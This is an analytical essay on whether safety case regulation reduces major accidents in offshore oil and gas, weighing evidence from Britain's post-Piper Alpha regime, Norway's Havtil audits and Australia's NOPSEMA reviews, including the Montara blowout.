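# Does safety case regulation work? Evidence from offshore oil and gas in Britain, Norway and Australia

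## What a safety case regime is, and what would show that it works

A safety case is a document in which the company running a hazardous installation sets out the major accidents that could happen there and argues that it controls them adequately. Under a safety case regime, the installation may not operate until a regulator has accepted that document, and inspectors then hold the company to what it wrote. Under prescriptive regulation, the older approach, the law states which equipment and procedures an installation must have, and inspectors check for them. Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil and gas in 1992, after the worst accident in the industry's history. Australia runs a similar system. Norway shares much of the philosophy but does not require the document, and the United States debated the idea after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010.

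### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On 6 July 1988 leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a production platform that the oil company Occidental operated in the British North Sea. The fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 men, of whom 165 were workers from the platform and two were rescuers (Pape 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*). Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed that night staff had tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing, according to a summary in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. Failings in Occidental's permit-to-work system, the paperwork that should tell one shift what another has taken apart, probably contributed. That system had already broken down in an earlier accident, for which a court had fined the company.

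Cullen also found fault with the regulator. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented the report to the Commons on 12 November (Hansard, 1990). He said that inspectors from his department had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, but that the system put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety. His Labour opponent, Frank Dobson, criticised the system more bluntly, saying there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that there were 60 inspectors in total, double the number in 1980.

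The report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Operators would have to write safety cases, and new installations would have to wait for the regulator to accept theirs. New regulations would mostly set goals and let operators decide how to meet them, though Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain. The new regulations would replace those made under a 1971 Act on matters such as construction, operational safety and emergency procedures. That Act was a response to the collapse of the drilling rig Sea Gem (Barrell, 1992, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*). The safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, with a transitional period.

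Much else changed in the same few years. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Barrell, who ran its new offshore division, reported that his staff had grown from about 100 to 226 in a year, and that the government had promised to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Parliament protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job. New rules on emergency shutdown valves had come in before Cullen reported. Comparing British offshore safety before and after 1993 therefore cannot separate the effect of the safety case from the effects of these other changes.

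### The British process, step by step

The current law for British offshore waters is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. It places the duties on a "duty holder", the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile rig. Its definition of a major accident includes fires, explosions, losses of well control and serious structural damage that kill or seriously injure people, or have significant potential to do so, but not an ordinary fall from a ladder.

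The duty holder begins by identifying hazards. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, calls for a systematic search and gives examples of methods, including the hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the plant and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design. The search has to cover both single failures and sequences, such as a gas release followed by a failure to isolate the leaking section.

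The next step is risk assessment, which estimates how likely each accident is and what it would do. Some duty holders use quantitative risk assessment, which calculates expected deaths from modelled accident frequencies and consequences. The original regulations required such calculations, but the 2005 version left duty holders to choose a method and explain their choice. Barrell had warned from the start that the numbers were no substitute for engineering judgement. The industry has typically treated a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death as the maximum tolerable for an individual worker.

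Besides staying under that ceiling, the duty holder must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The duty holder weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits.

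In its assessment principles, HSE values a life at £1 million and notes that offshore companies typically multiply this by six to allow for gross disproportion. HSE regards six as the minimum. Suppose a fire wall would save one life over a platform's lifetime. If the wall cost £4 million, the company should still build it, because the cost is below £6 million. If it cost £10 million, the company could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. In practice, such calculations decide few cases. Inspectors mostly ask whether the company follows recognised good practice, and *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) describes HSE as having retreated from cost-benefit analysis over the years. Since the 2005 regulations, the safety case has not had to contain an explicit ALARP demonstration, but it must show that the duty holder will comply with the law, which includes the ALARP duty.

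The operator of a new production platform must submit the safety case at least six months before starting up, and the owner of a mobile rig at least three months before. Assessors first review the case and, under HSE's workflow, send it back if it has little prospect of acceptance. Otherwise, they test it against the published principles and may ask for more information or changes. The installation may operate only after the regulator accepts the case.

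Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the duty holder must follow the safety procedures it describes and can be prosecuted for failing to do so. An independent verifier examines the equipment on which major accident control depends, and inspectors visit the installation. The regulator can order revisions to the case and, if the duty holder does not produce acceptable ones, suspend it, which shuts the installation down. The regulator must also accept any material changes. At least every five years, the duty holder must review the whole case and send the regulator a summary. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, the regulator may order a review sooner if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation.

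### What acceptance means

Acceptance of a safety case means that, in the assessors' professional judgement, the document contains a reasoned case. It "does not mean that the installation is safe", according to *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance to its inspectors on enforcing those regulations. HSE interprets the duty to "demonstrate" adequate control as a duty to show it, not to prove it. Assessors work from the text and the company's clarifications, and do not check the case against the platform before accepting it. They can even accept a case that reveals breaches of the law, provided it includes a plan to put each of them right. They should refuse a case if the hazard identification is too weak to support the decisions based on it, or if further precautions are reasonably practicable.

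Acceptance is therefore evidence about the quality of the argument in the safety case, while the verifier and the inspectors check whether the fire pumps start. Barrell still defended requiring acceptance. He argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration of safety and then decline to rule on it, and that offshore workers, who are isolated and exposed, deserved more assurance than the onshore rules of the time gave.

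Hopkins, a professor emeritus at the Australian National University, uses the Royal Air Force's safety case for its Nimrod aircraft to show what can happen without outside review. The safety case passed an internal approval meeting without independent scrutiny, but it had missed the hazards that brought down a Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. He says a safety case regime needs five things: systematic hazard management, workforce involvement, a case made to the regulator, a competent and independent regulator, and a general legal duty to reduce risk. This definition is sensible, but if every failure is taken to show only that one of the five was missing, no evidence could count against the regime. A fair test has to assess the regime with regulators as countries actually staff and fund them.

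### How the other countries differ

Australia's regime is the closest to Britain's. EDO's *Offshore Petroleum Factsheet Series Key Terms and Definitions* (2026) explains that offshore petroleum activities there cannot begin until the national regulator, NOPSEMA, has accepted detailed risk management plans. A key requirement of the safety case, according to NOPSEMA's *Offshore petroleum safety case approvals* (2023), is to demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The two regimes differ in procedure. Australian operators must submit other plans besides the safety case, including one for managing each well. They must also revise the safety case after five years, whereas a British duty holder reviews it and sends a summary.

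Norway sets goals in law and requires companies to obtain the regulator's consent for major activities, but it does not require a British-style safety case. ICF International's *International Offshore Energy Exploration and Production Profiles and Regulatory System Evaluation* (2015), which compares 17 countries for the American regulator, calls the Norwegian system a hybrid, mainly goal-setting but with many prescriptive requirements. The study's summary loosely groups Norway with the safety case countries, as is common in this debate.

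Before 2010, the United States relied mainly on prescriptive rules and inspection. Companies needed separate permits for successive phases of work, and the rules specified equipment and procedures in detail. Hopkins notes that American regulators did not judge a company's hazard management plan before letting it start work. He also points out that safety case regimes keep fixed rules, contrary to a common American belief. A British or Australian operator names technical standards in its safety case, and the regulator can enforce them.

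These differences limit the conclusions that each country's record can support. A good Norwegian record supports goal-setting directly but safety cases only indirectly. If Norway did as well as Britain, that would, if anything, suggest that the safety case document is unnecessary. Comparing Britain with Australia is more useful for learning how to run a safety case regime than for deciding whether to have one.

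### Three questions in one

Saying that a safety case regime works can mean that companies manage risk better, that accidents fall, or that the regime achieves more than the alternative would for the same money. Meeting one of these tests does not guarantee meeting the others. A company may understand its hazards far better after writing a safety case but still neglect maintenance. Accidents may fall because old platforms close or fewer people work offshore. And a regime may prevent accidents, but fewer than if the same money had been spent on extra inspectors under the old rules.

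Much of the argument for the regime concerns management. Barrell justified the effort of writing a safety case largely on the grounds that it would give operators greater understanding and control. HSE carried out an interim evaluation in 1995. Hopkins quotes Wilkinson, a former British regulator, as saying that managers and most of the workforce at hazardous sites think safety cases are very successful. Such opinions are useful evidence of whether companies now think harder about explosions, but much weaker evidence of how many explosions there will be. Wilkinson himself left it to future historians to judge whether safety cases are effective.

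Testing the claim about accidents requires estimating what would have happened under a different regime. When introducing the 2006 assessment principles, Taf Powell, the head of HSE's offshore division, pointed to a fall in incidents and said he believed the safety case regulations had played a significant part. That role is an inference, and the larger budget and the new regulator could also explain the observed fall. Comparing the benefit with the cost is harder still, because it requires knowing how large the benefit is as well as whether there is one.

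### Why major accidents cannot settle it

Disasters are too rare for a count of them to show whether a safety case regime works. Hopkins describes a 2006 study that HSE commissioned on Britain's onshore regime as probably the most serious attempt to measure such an effect. The study found no direct evidence that the risk of major accidents was falling, but added that such rare events would be unlikely to yield statistically robust evidence even if the regime worked.

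A hypothetical calculation shows how bad the problem is. Suppose that under the old regime a country has a 1 in 20 chance of an offshore disaster each year, that a new regime halves this to 1 in 40, and that each year is independent of the last. The chances of twenty years without a disaster are then:

- old regime: (19/20)^20, or about 36%
- new regime: (39/40)^20, or about 60%

Halving the risk of disaster would be a large effect, but twenty years without a disaster would be only weak evidence of it. Such a run is about 1.7 times as likely under the new regime as under the old one, so someone who began at even odds should end up about 63% confident that the regime had halved the risk. A disaster would also be weak evidence. The chance of at least one in twenty years is 64% under the old regime and 40% under the new, so it would favour the old regime's rate by only 1.6 to 1. Reaching odds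 of 20 to 1 from clean years alone would take about 115 of them, and the chance of so long a run is only about 5% even under the new regime.

Real records are harder to interpret than this, because nobody knows the starting risk and it changes over time. Pooling several countries adds years of data, but it mixes different waters, platforms and reporting rules. Regulators know that a period without a disaster proves little. Havtil's *Dialogue no.1 2018* (2018), a magazine from the Norwegian regulator, justifies revisiting Piper Alpha on the ground that a disaster could happen again despite the current high level of safety.

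So researchers study more frequent events. The most relevant are precursor events, incidents that could have become major accidents if more barriers had failed. ICF International recommends tracking small ones, such as minor hydrocarbon releases and leaking well barriers, because the absence of major events can create a false sense of security. Piper Alpha began with a leak, so fewer leaks should mean fewer chances of an explosion. But counting leaks does not test whether the shutdown valves, fire pumps and evacuation plans would work after one, and the count depends on companies reporting honestly.

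Injury rates are based on larger numbers but are less relevant, because most injuries come from falls and crushed hands, which a company can reduce without reducing the risk of a blowout. Surveys can show whether workers and managers believe that control has improved. Auditors can check whether the controls promised in a safety case exist on the platform and work, which acceptance of the safety case does not establish. An audit is the most direct test of this, but it can find only what the auditor thinks to look for.

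## Official evaluations and trends over time in Britain and Norway

Britain started evaluating its safety case regime before the regime was fully in force. The Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, did not want to wait until 1997 or later for results, so HSE moved the main evaluation forward to 1996 and first published *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). University of Aberdeen researchers carried out three of the interim evaluation's five studies: interviews with managers, a questionnaire for workers and a survey of costs. HSE did the other two, using the safety cases it had assessed. HSE concluded that the regulations appeared to be having a positive impact and that there was evidence of a substantial reduction in risk.

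### What managers and workers reported in 1995

The researchers interviewed managers at 21 duty holders, of which 16 were oil and gas operators and five owned drilling rigs. Nine of the companies credited the regulations with changing how they managed safety. Of the other twelve, ten said the main influence was the Cullen report. Some managers also mentioned general health and safety law and new ideas in business management, and one called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence". These answers are not strong evidence against safety cases, because Cullen had recommended them and some companies acted before the law required them to. However, the interviews cannot be used to separate the effect of the regulations from that of the inquiry or the disaster.

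Most managers thought that changes in procedures and attitudes mattered more than new equipment, and they expected fewer accidents in the long run. They also complained about paperwork, and the drilling companies doubted that rules written after a fire on a production platform suited them. Three smaller companies could not spare the time to take part, so the survey probably understates the burden on small firms. The researchers said that a full evaluation would have to examine company documents and how supervisors actually worked, which they did not have time to do.

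For the workers' survey, the researchers handed out questionnaires mainly at heliports and got 1,102 back. 72% of respondents said the requirement for every installation to have an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. Only eight people felt less confident. However, almost one in four respondents thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than one in five thought HSE wrote it, so some of the reported confidence was probably based on a misunderstanding of the regime.

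HSE's records are better evidence that the regime changed what companies did. By the end of March 1995, its assessors had raised 588 issues serious enough to threaten acceptance of a safety case, and companies had resolved 545 of them. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. Another agreed to protect the route to a rig's lifeboats from heat. A third withdrew its safety case and stopped offering its rig in Britain after HSE objected that it had not shown the risks to be tolerable. These changes can be traced to HSE's assessments, although nobody can say how many deaths they prevented.

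### Costs and expected benefits

The Aberdeen researchers estimated that complying with the safety case regulations would cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. The researchers put all spending prompted by Piper Alpha and the Cullen report at £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. OPERATORS COMPLETE SAFETY IMPROVEMENTS* (1995) reported a much higher figure from the operators' association, £5 billion for 219 installations, which covered the new offshore regulations as a whole. Companies told the Aberdeen researchers that they found it hard to separate safety case spending from the rest.

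HSE's economists had forecast that the regulations would cost £1.55 billion to £2.4 billion over the 15 years to 2006 and bring benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion. They expected only £1.1 billion of the benefit to come from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the rest from a reduction in smaller accidents as safety management improved. The regime was designed to prevent another Piper Alpha, but on these figures preventing disasters would not have covered even the lowest estimate of its cost. By 1995 companies could put a price on only small savings, but the economists had expected the benefits to be modest at first.

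### The "70% reduction" in risk

The evaluation's best-known figure comes from 13 safety cases with enough data to compare risk before and after improvements. Each safety case gave the calculated yearly risk of death for an individual on the installation. HSE combined these figures with the number of people who worked there, including those on leave, to get the expected deaths per year. Across the 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%.

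Three production platforms from the 1970s accounted for 82% of that reduction, or about 2.3 deaths a year, and the other ten installations together for about 0.5. A recalculation from HSE's table shows that expected deaths on those ten fell by a little over half, and on one of them the risk did not change. The size of the average reduction therefore depends heavily on how many old platforms are in the sample, and HSE had not formally tested whether its sample was representative.

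The starting figure is also implausibly high for the industry as a whole. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce. If they were typical, four deaths a year among their workers would mean about 50 a year across the industry, equivalent to a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha every three or four years. Britain had had one such disaster in about three decades of offshore drilling and production. Either the sample was unusually dangerous or the calculations overstated the risk. HSE argued that many of the errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is reasonable if the calculations exaggerated both risks by the same proportion, but nobody had checked whether they did.

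The 70% reduction was a projection. Operators and their contractors calculated it, and their "after" figures assumed that companies would finish work they had only planned. HSE acknowledged this and called the reduction "potential". It also said that the reduction probably had several causes. For example, the three old platforms were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons.

Baily, an HSE inspector, soon dropped these qualifications. His article *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996) said the evaluation had estimated a reduction of about 70% in average individual risk "through the safety case regime". This presented a potential reduction with several causes as one already achieved by the regime alone. The article also gives a reason for caution about the planned work. HSE had accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations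 that it assessed by the November 1995 deadline, many of them on the basis of promised improvements. By the following summer, companies were reconsidering some of those promises and looking for other ways to meet the same objectives.

HSE had promised a fuller evaluation for 1996, with better data on costs and risk. This seems to have become AUPEC's *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999), a study for HSE that appeared three years late. Officials later made little use of it in defending the regime. When HSE reviewed the 2005 regulations in 2020, it noted that Aberdeen University had reviewed the requirements in 1999 and that the Health and Safety Commission had judged them fundamentally sound in 2004. It cited no measured fall in risk from that work.

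### Later official reviews

HSE's later study *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* did try to estimate what would have happened under different rules. It covered only one part of the regime, the independent verification of safety-critical equipment. Before 1996, installations had needed a certificate of fitness instead, and the study set out to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those of continued certification. The researchers had too little cost data and could not separate the effect of verification from other influences, so they interviewed people in the industry. Since this method failed for a narrow change with an obvious predecessor, it is unlikely to work for the whole regime.

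The official reviews of 2020 did not attempt such a comparison. The law required HSE to review the 2015 regulations, including whether they had achieved their objective of reducing the risk of major accidents. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, compiled the evidence. Burger's team asked three groups whether they agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore:

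- duty holders: 20 of 21 agreed
- safety representatives: 12 of 14 agreed
- HSE inspectors: 13 of 14 agreed

From these answers, Burger concluded that the regime had achieved its objective and was still "fit for purpose". But the survey collected opinions about effectiveness. It named no alternative regime for comparison, and respondents did not have to point to any change in leaks or accidents. The duty holders took part through trade associations whose industry had helped design the system, and the inspectors ran it. Their near-unanimity still suggests that the regime is workable and has support, since companies often complain about regulations they consider useless.

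The one duty holder who disagreed said that a company's whole management system controls the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". Burger gave this view little weight because nobody else in the survey expressed it. Yet the UK Government's main report on the same review records that safety cases were becoming longer, less effective and unsuitable for sharing with workers. The paperwork that managers had complained about in 1995 was still a problem.

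The main report recommended keeping the regulations. It found that the 2015 changes had maintained protection for workers but had not necessarily improved it. The one-off cost of moving to the new version was about £43 million, compared with a forecast of about £66 million. HSE left assessment of the continuing costs and effects to the next review, because installations had only just finished the transition.

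### Leaks in British waters

Hydrocarbon releases are common enough to analyse statistically. Britain recorded 4,294 between 1992 and 2012, an average of 215 a year. HSE classed 192 as major and split the rest almost evenly between significant and minor. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp used the records from 1995 to 2011 in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* to test whether the safety case regime had an effect.

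For each year, they grouped installations by type, region, water depth and age, and counted the leaks in each group. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(expected leaks) = a + b × year + effects of type, region, depth and age + ln(number of installations)

The last term turns the result into a rate per installation. The rate ratio, e^b, gives each year's leak rate as a fraction of the previous year's, so a ratio of 1 would mean no trend. The main result was 0.964, a statistically significant fall of about 3.6% a year.

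The result depends on what else goes into the model. The economists used two standard models for counts. The simpler one, the Poisson model, assumes less random variation than the leak data show, so the negative binomial model, which allows for more, is the better choice. These are the yearly rate ratios from each, with standard errors in brackets:

| Factors in the model | Poisson | Negative binomial |
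|---|---|---|
| Year and installation characteristics | 0.968 (0.007) | 0.964 (0.015) |
| The same, plus oil price | 0.992 (0.017) | 0.949 (0.029) |
| The same, plus oil price and production | 1.021 (0.029) | 0.971 (0.044) |

Only the trends in the top row are statistically significant. Oil price belongs in the model because companies may cut maintenance when prices are low or push production when they are high. In the negative binomial model, adding oil price makes the estimated fall steeper but much less certain, with a 95% range from a fall of about 11% a year to a rise of about 1%. Oil prices rose over much of the period, which makes it hard to separate the effect of price from the trend over time. Leaks may still have fallen, but the trend cannot be estimated precisely once price is taken into account.

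Acheampong and colleagues also report a 21% reduction in leaks from 1995 to 2011, but their own estimate of a 3.6% fall each year compounds to about 44% over those 16 years (1 − 0.964^16). The 21% comes from a different estimate, −0.209, which is the average yearly change in the *number* of leaks in a group of installations. The economists read it as a percentage change over the whole period.

Another problem is that the model appears to use only 534 of 1,020 possible groups. The paper labels the other 486 "zero-observations". Leaving them out is harmless if they had no installations, but if they had installations and no leaks, the analysis discarded the best performers and the trend could be wrong in either direction.

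The fall came mostly after 2004, which the average rate obscures. The economists' year-by-year estimates put leaks per installation between 5% below and 8% above the 1995 level until 2004, then 10% below it in 2005, 26% below in 2006 and 41% below in 2010. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level. The paper does not explain this jump, which looks more like a fault in the data than a real increase in leaks.

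Before the regime began, HSE's economists thought that better management should easily reduce risk by 5% to 10% a year for five years, then by 2.5% to 5% a year for another five. That compounds to a reduction of between 32% and 54% over a decade. Leaks are only one measure of risk, and any gains before 1995 would not appear in this analysis. More complete reporting could also have hidden a real fall. Still, about a decade of flat leak rates does not fit the quick improvement they expected.

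The later fall may have come because companies needed ten years to learn how to use the regime, but other things also changed in the mid-2000s. HSE was inspecting ageing platforms more closely, and revised safety case regulations took effect in April 2006. By HSE's estimate, the revision cut the submissions over a production installation's 25-year life from about 16 to 6, which let inspectors spend less time on documents and more on checking what companies did. If regulation caused the fall, the extra inspection may have contributed more than the safety case.

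The regression cannot show which of these explanations is right. It has no data from before the regime and no comparison country, so it uses the passage of time as a proxy for the effect of regulation. Better technology would produce the same downward trend. The economists also had no figures for maintenance spending, which companies keep confidential, and did not know how HSE chose its inspection targets, though maintenance and inspection are two of the main ways a regime might reduce leaks.

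The raw figures for major releases are more encouraging. Their average fell from 19 a year in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12, a drop of about 80%. These are the leaks most likely to start a disaster, and companies would find them harder to overlook than small ones. The regression treats every leak alike, and since major releases make up less than 5% of the total, a large improvement in them could have almost no effect on its result. However, the raw count does not adjust for changes in the number, type or age of installations, and like the regression, it does not show what caused the change.

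### Norway's precursor events

The British regression lacks a comparison, and Norway provides a rough one. Norway's regulator, Havtil, tracks precursor events such as hydrocarbon leaks and losses of well control in its annual report on risk levels, RNNP. These events fell from 2005 to 2013 and then stayed level to 2021.

Incidents in Norway began to fall at about the same time as leaks in Britain, although Norway had no British-style safety case. This makes it harder to credit the safety case for Britain's improvement. Companies that work on both sides of the North Sea share technology and management methods, which could have reduced leaks in both countries. The comparison is loose, though, because the British estimates cover leaks per installation while the Norwegian series covers a wider set of incidents.

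Norway's record also shows why a trend is a poor measure of whether a regime works. Precursor events fell until 2013 and then stopped falling, but goal-setting regulation was in place throughout. Anyone who credits the regulation with the earlier improvement also has to explain why the improvement didn't continue. Companies may have already made the easiest improvements, or the regulation may have been preventing a rise as installations aged. Both explanations are plausible, but the trend alone can't confirm either.

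Norwegian research on individual leaks gives some support to the idea behind both regimes, that management matters. Acheampong and colleagues cite a study of leaks from 2008 to 2014, which found that they happened most often during preventive maintenance, typically on night shifts. Another study found that installations with more leaks scored worse on a survey of workers about safety on board. However, the leaks happened in the twelve months before the survey, so the poor scores may have been a reaction to them.

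## Audits of regulators and accidents under their supervision

Leak counts can show that an industry is getting safer, but not whether its regulator contributed. Audits and accident inquiries give better evidence of the regulator's effect because they follow particular problems from start to finish. An auditor can read the file on a platform to see whether inspectors noticed a fault, whether the company fixed it and whether anyone went back to check. If inspectors report the same fault for five years and the company doesn't fix it, supervision failed in that case, even if the industry as a whole became safer.

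Audits can show how a regime fails, but not how often accidents happen under it. Auditors tend to pick cases where something went wrong, and a blowout that a good inspection prevented doesn't lead to an inquiry. Investigators also know that an accident followed, which makes the early warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

### Norway's Auditor General

The harshest audit is by Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019), which checks the government's work for parliament. The office examined how Havtil, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority, supervised companies between 2013 and 2017, concentrating on the Goliat production platform, the Songa Endurance drilling rig and the onshore plants at Mongstad and Nyhamna. It concluded that in these cases supervision had a limited impact on how companies handled safety. It called this "serious", the second-highest of its four grades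 of criticism.

The main problem at Goliat was ignition sources, meaning equipment that could ignite leaking gas. Havtil repeatedly reported breaches on this and other subjects between 2012 and 2017. In January 2016 it nevertheless gave the operator, Eni, consent to start using the platform, on condition that Eni and its partner Equinor document that they had met specific requirements. Havtil accepted a presentation at a meeting instead of asking for the documents. It already knew that Eni had misclassified jobs in its management system and so had no complete list of the remaining work. Equinor had reviewed the platform's readiness at Havtil's instigation, but Havtil did not ask for the report, which became available only after the consent and described great uncertainty about how much work on ignition sources remained.

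Eni said it had corrected the serious breaches when it had not. Goliat had been operating for about eighteen months when Havtil, following up a report of concern about the electrical system in autumn 2017, ordered Eni to stop production. This time the inspectors checked the work before they let Eni restart. This was the only time in the period that Havtil suspended a company's operations, and Havtil had never imposed a fine.

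In autumn 2016, the Songa Endurance, a rig working for Equinor, had a serious well-control incident. It was one of five serious incidents since 2004 that shared many of the same underlying causes. After three of them, in 2010, 2012 and 2016, Havtil ordered Equinor to work out why its earlier corrective measures had not been effective. The first two orders did not prevent another serious incident with similar causes. Equinor's own investigation of the 2016 incident found that putting financial concerns ahead of safety had played a key part.

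Havtil knew about recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog at Mongstad. When it audited maintenance there in 2016, it examined the management system but not the condition of the plant. Later that year there was a serious gas leak, and several breaches of the regulations contributed directly to it. Equinor knew more about the problems than it had told the inspectors. The auditors who examined Havtil also criticised it for missing weaknesses in Equinor's cyber security, which came to light after an incident at Mongstad in 2014.

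The auditors judged that Havtil generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well, and their conclusions use the Nyhamna case mainly to support this point. They also limited their criticism of Havtil's methods to "individual instances". A summary on the Office of the Auditor General's website omits that limit and states that the regulator "does not detect serious security concerns", which is too general a claim to base on four cases.

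### The replies, and how far they answer the criticism

Anniken Hauglie, the minister responsible, replied that the four cases were unusually demanding and did not represent the industry or Havtil's work as a whole. She defended a strategy of dialogue and trust, saying it places responsibility clearly on the companies and lets the regulator send a stronger signal when it loses confidence in one. But she accepted that Havtil might need to be clearer in its use of sanctions and check that companies obeyed its orders.

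Anne Myhrvold, director general of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), made a similar argument in *Honestly speaking*, an interview in the regulator's own journal. She said that the model would collapse if the regulator could not rely on the companies, and that exceptions such as Goliat were rare. Havtil would now demand better documentation that companies had corrected breaches, and would check for itself where necessary.

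The auditors had picked sites that needed particular attention. But they pointed out that Havtil had also supervised these sites more closely than usual, and it would be odd if lighter supervision of the same companies had worked better. Equinor, which had a central role in three of the four cases, is responsible for over 70% of Norwegian petroleum activity, so the problems were not confined to fringe operators. Myhrvold's claim that the exceptions are rare is hard to assess because, as the auditors complained, Havtil too often took companies at their word. A regulator that does not verify repairs cannot know how many companies misreport them. Most companies may well be honest, but this audit would not show that because of how it chose its sites.

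Less than a year before this criticism, in April 2018, the government had presented parliament with a white paper that described the regime as robust and well functioning, with a high level of safety, and parliament widely endorsed it. The two assessments are compatible. The auditors also noted that Havtil's sector had had no major accident since 1985, although many serious incidents could have become one.

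They did object that the labour ministry relied on what companies said at annual meetings to measure Havtil's effectiveness, and the minister agreed that this information was inadequate. The British survey of 2019 has much the same weakness. The ministry then hired the consultancy Safetec to assess how Havtil had responded to the white paper's call for clearer supervision and what concrete results had followed, according to the contract notice, *Evaluation of the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's follow-up* (Arbeids- og sosialdepartementet, 2021). These questions are narrower than whether goal-setting regulation prevents accidents.

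None of this is direct evidence against the safety case, since Norway does not require one. But consent at Goliat served the same purpose as acceptance does in Britain. Eni could not start until the regulator was satisfied, and the regulator relied largely on what the companies told it. British assessors also accept a safety case without first comparing it with the platform, so a similar failure is plausible in Britain, although the independent verifier would have a chance to catch it.

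### Montara: a failed safety case or a gap in the law?

On 21 August 2009 a well on the Montara field in the Timor Sea, off north-western Australia, began leaking oil and gas. Everyone on the rig got off safely, but the leak lasted more than ten weeks. The Montara Commission of Inquiry, which reported in 2010, found that the operator, PTTEP Australasia, had relied on cement at the bottom of the well without testing it properly, and had never installed one of the caps meant to back up the cement.

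Australia had a safety case regime at the time, but the well was largely outside it. The national regulator, NOPSA (later NOPSEMA), accepted safety cases for rigs and platforms, while other authorities oversaw the wells. At Montara, that authority was the Northern Territory's resources department. The department had approved the company's plans for the well, but in the commission's view it supervised so lightly that it had little chance of discovering the company's poor practices. *Second Triennial Review of the Operational Effectiveness of the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority* (Raper, Kantsler and Stewart-Crompton, 2011) reports that NOPSA took over regulation of well operations in April 2011 in response to the commission's recommendation.

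Montara is therefore weak evidence against safety cases, but it still reflects badly on the Australian regime. Because a blowout is one of the worst things that can happen to a drilling rig, it makes little sense for one authority to judge the safety of the rig while another judges the well underneath it. The well's regulator also worked by approving written plans, and calling such a plan a safety case does not help if nobody checks that the company follows it. Anyone who counts Australia's good years in favour of its regime must also count the year of the Montara blowout against it.

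### Three favourable reviews in Australia

Australian law requires periodic reviews of the offshore regulator, and those of 2011, 2015 and 2020 were all favourable. In 2011, Raper and colleagues judged NOPSA effective. The *2015 Operational Review of the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority* (Fitzpatrick, Agostini and Wilkinson, 2015) judged its successor, NOPSEMA, effective too. The *2020 Statutory Review of the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority*, by the consultancy Deloitte, called NOPSEMA competent.

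The reviewers mostly asked whether the regulator had suitable staff, powers and procedures, whereas the Norwegian auditors asked what happened after inspectors found a fault. Raper and colleagues held discussions with interested parties, received six written submissions and looked at industry data. The 2015 panel also read a selection of safety case assessments and inspection reports and found that they focused clearly on major accidents, but this is evidence only of what inspectors were trying to do. Deloitte consulted most widely, through a detailed industry survey, a workshop and attendance at the regulator's management meetings. It warned, however, that its review was not an assurance audit and that it had generally not verified what officials told it.

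The safety data in these reviews are less favourable than the verdicts. In 2010 Australian companies recorded 5.20 injuries per million hours worked, about three times the average of 1.68 among members of the international producers' association. Injuries had fallen, but dangerous occurrences had improved little or not at all, which Raper and colleagues said they found difficult to explain. In the regulator's own data, the injury rate fell from 13.07 per million hours in 2005 to 4.04 in 2014. But Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no sustained reduction in hydrocarbon releases, and companies were reporting more damage to safety-critical equipment. The panel's finding that NOPSEMA was effective on major accidents therefore rests mainly on the regulator's priorities and working methods, since hydrocarbon releases were the one outcome that might have confirmed it.

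In 2011 Australia's unions told the reviewers that the regime itself was deregulated, opaque and closed to workers, and that NOPSA relied too heavily on safety cases without a framework of minimum standards behind them. They wanted more prescriptive rules and stronger powers for health and safety representatives. Raper and colleagues replied that their terms of reference covered how the regulator operated, not the principles behind the law, and that no Australian government questioned those principles. This is a fair reason not to answer the unions, but it means the favourable review did not test whether they were right.

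Companies supported the regime in principle, but said in 2011 that safety cases were too large and detailed to be much use to workers offshore. Consultants wrote many of them, often from a template that tended to include too much information. Raper and colleagues thought some of this was unavoidable, because a safety case that suited workers perfectly would probably not contain enough for the regulator to accept it. They also pointed out that operating manuals existed to turn safety cases into practical instructions. In 2020 Deloitte heard similar complaints and found them "compelling". It concluded that companies and the regulator were not getting full value from safety cases and the other plans that NOPSEMA must accept. NOPSEMA complained that some companies submitted weak documents and relied on its assessors to find the deficiencies, although the safety case was supposed to make companies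 do that thinking themselves.

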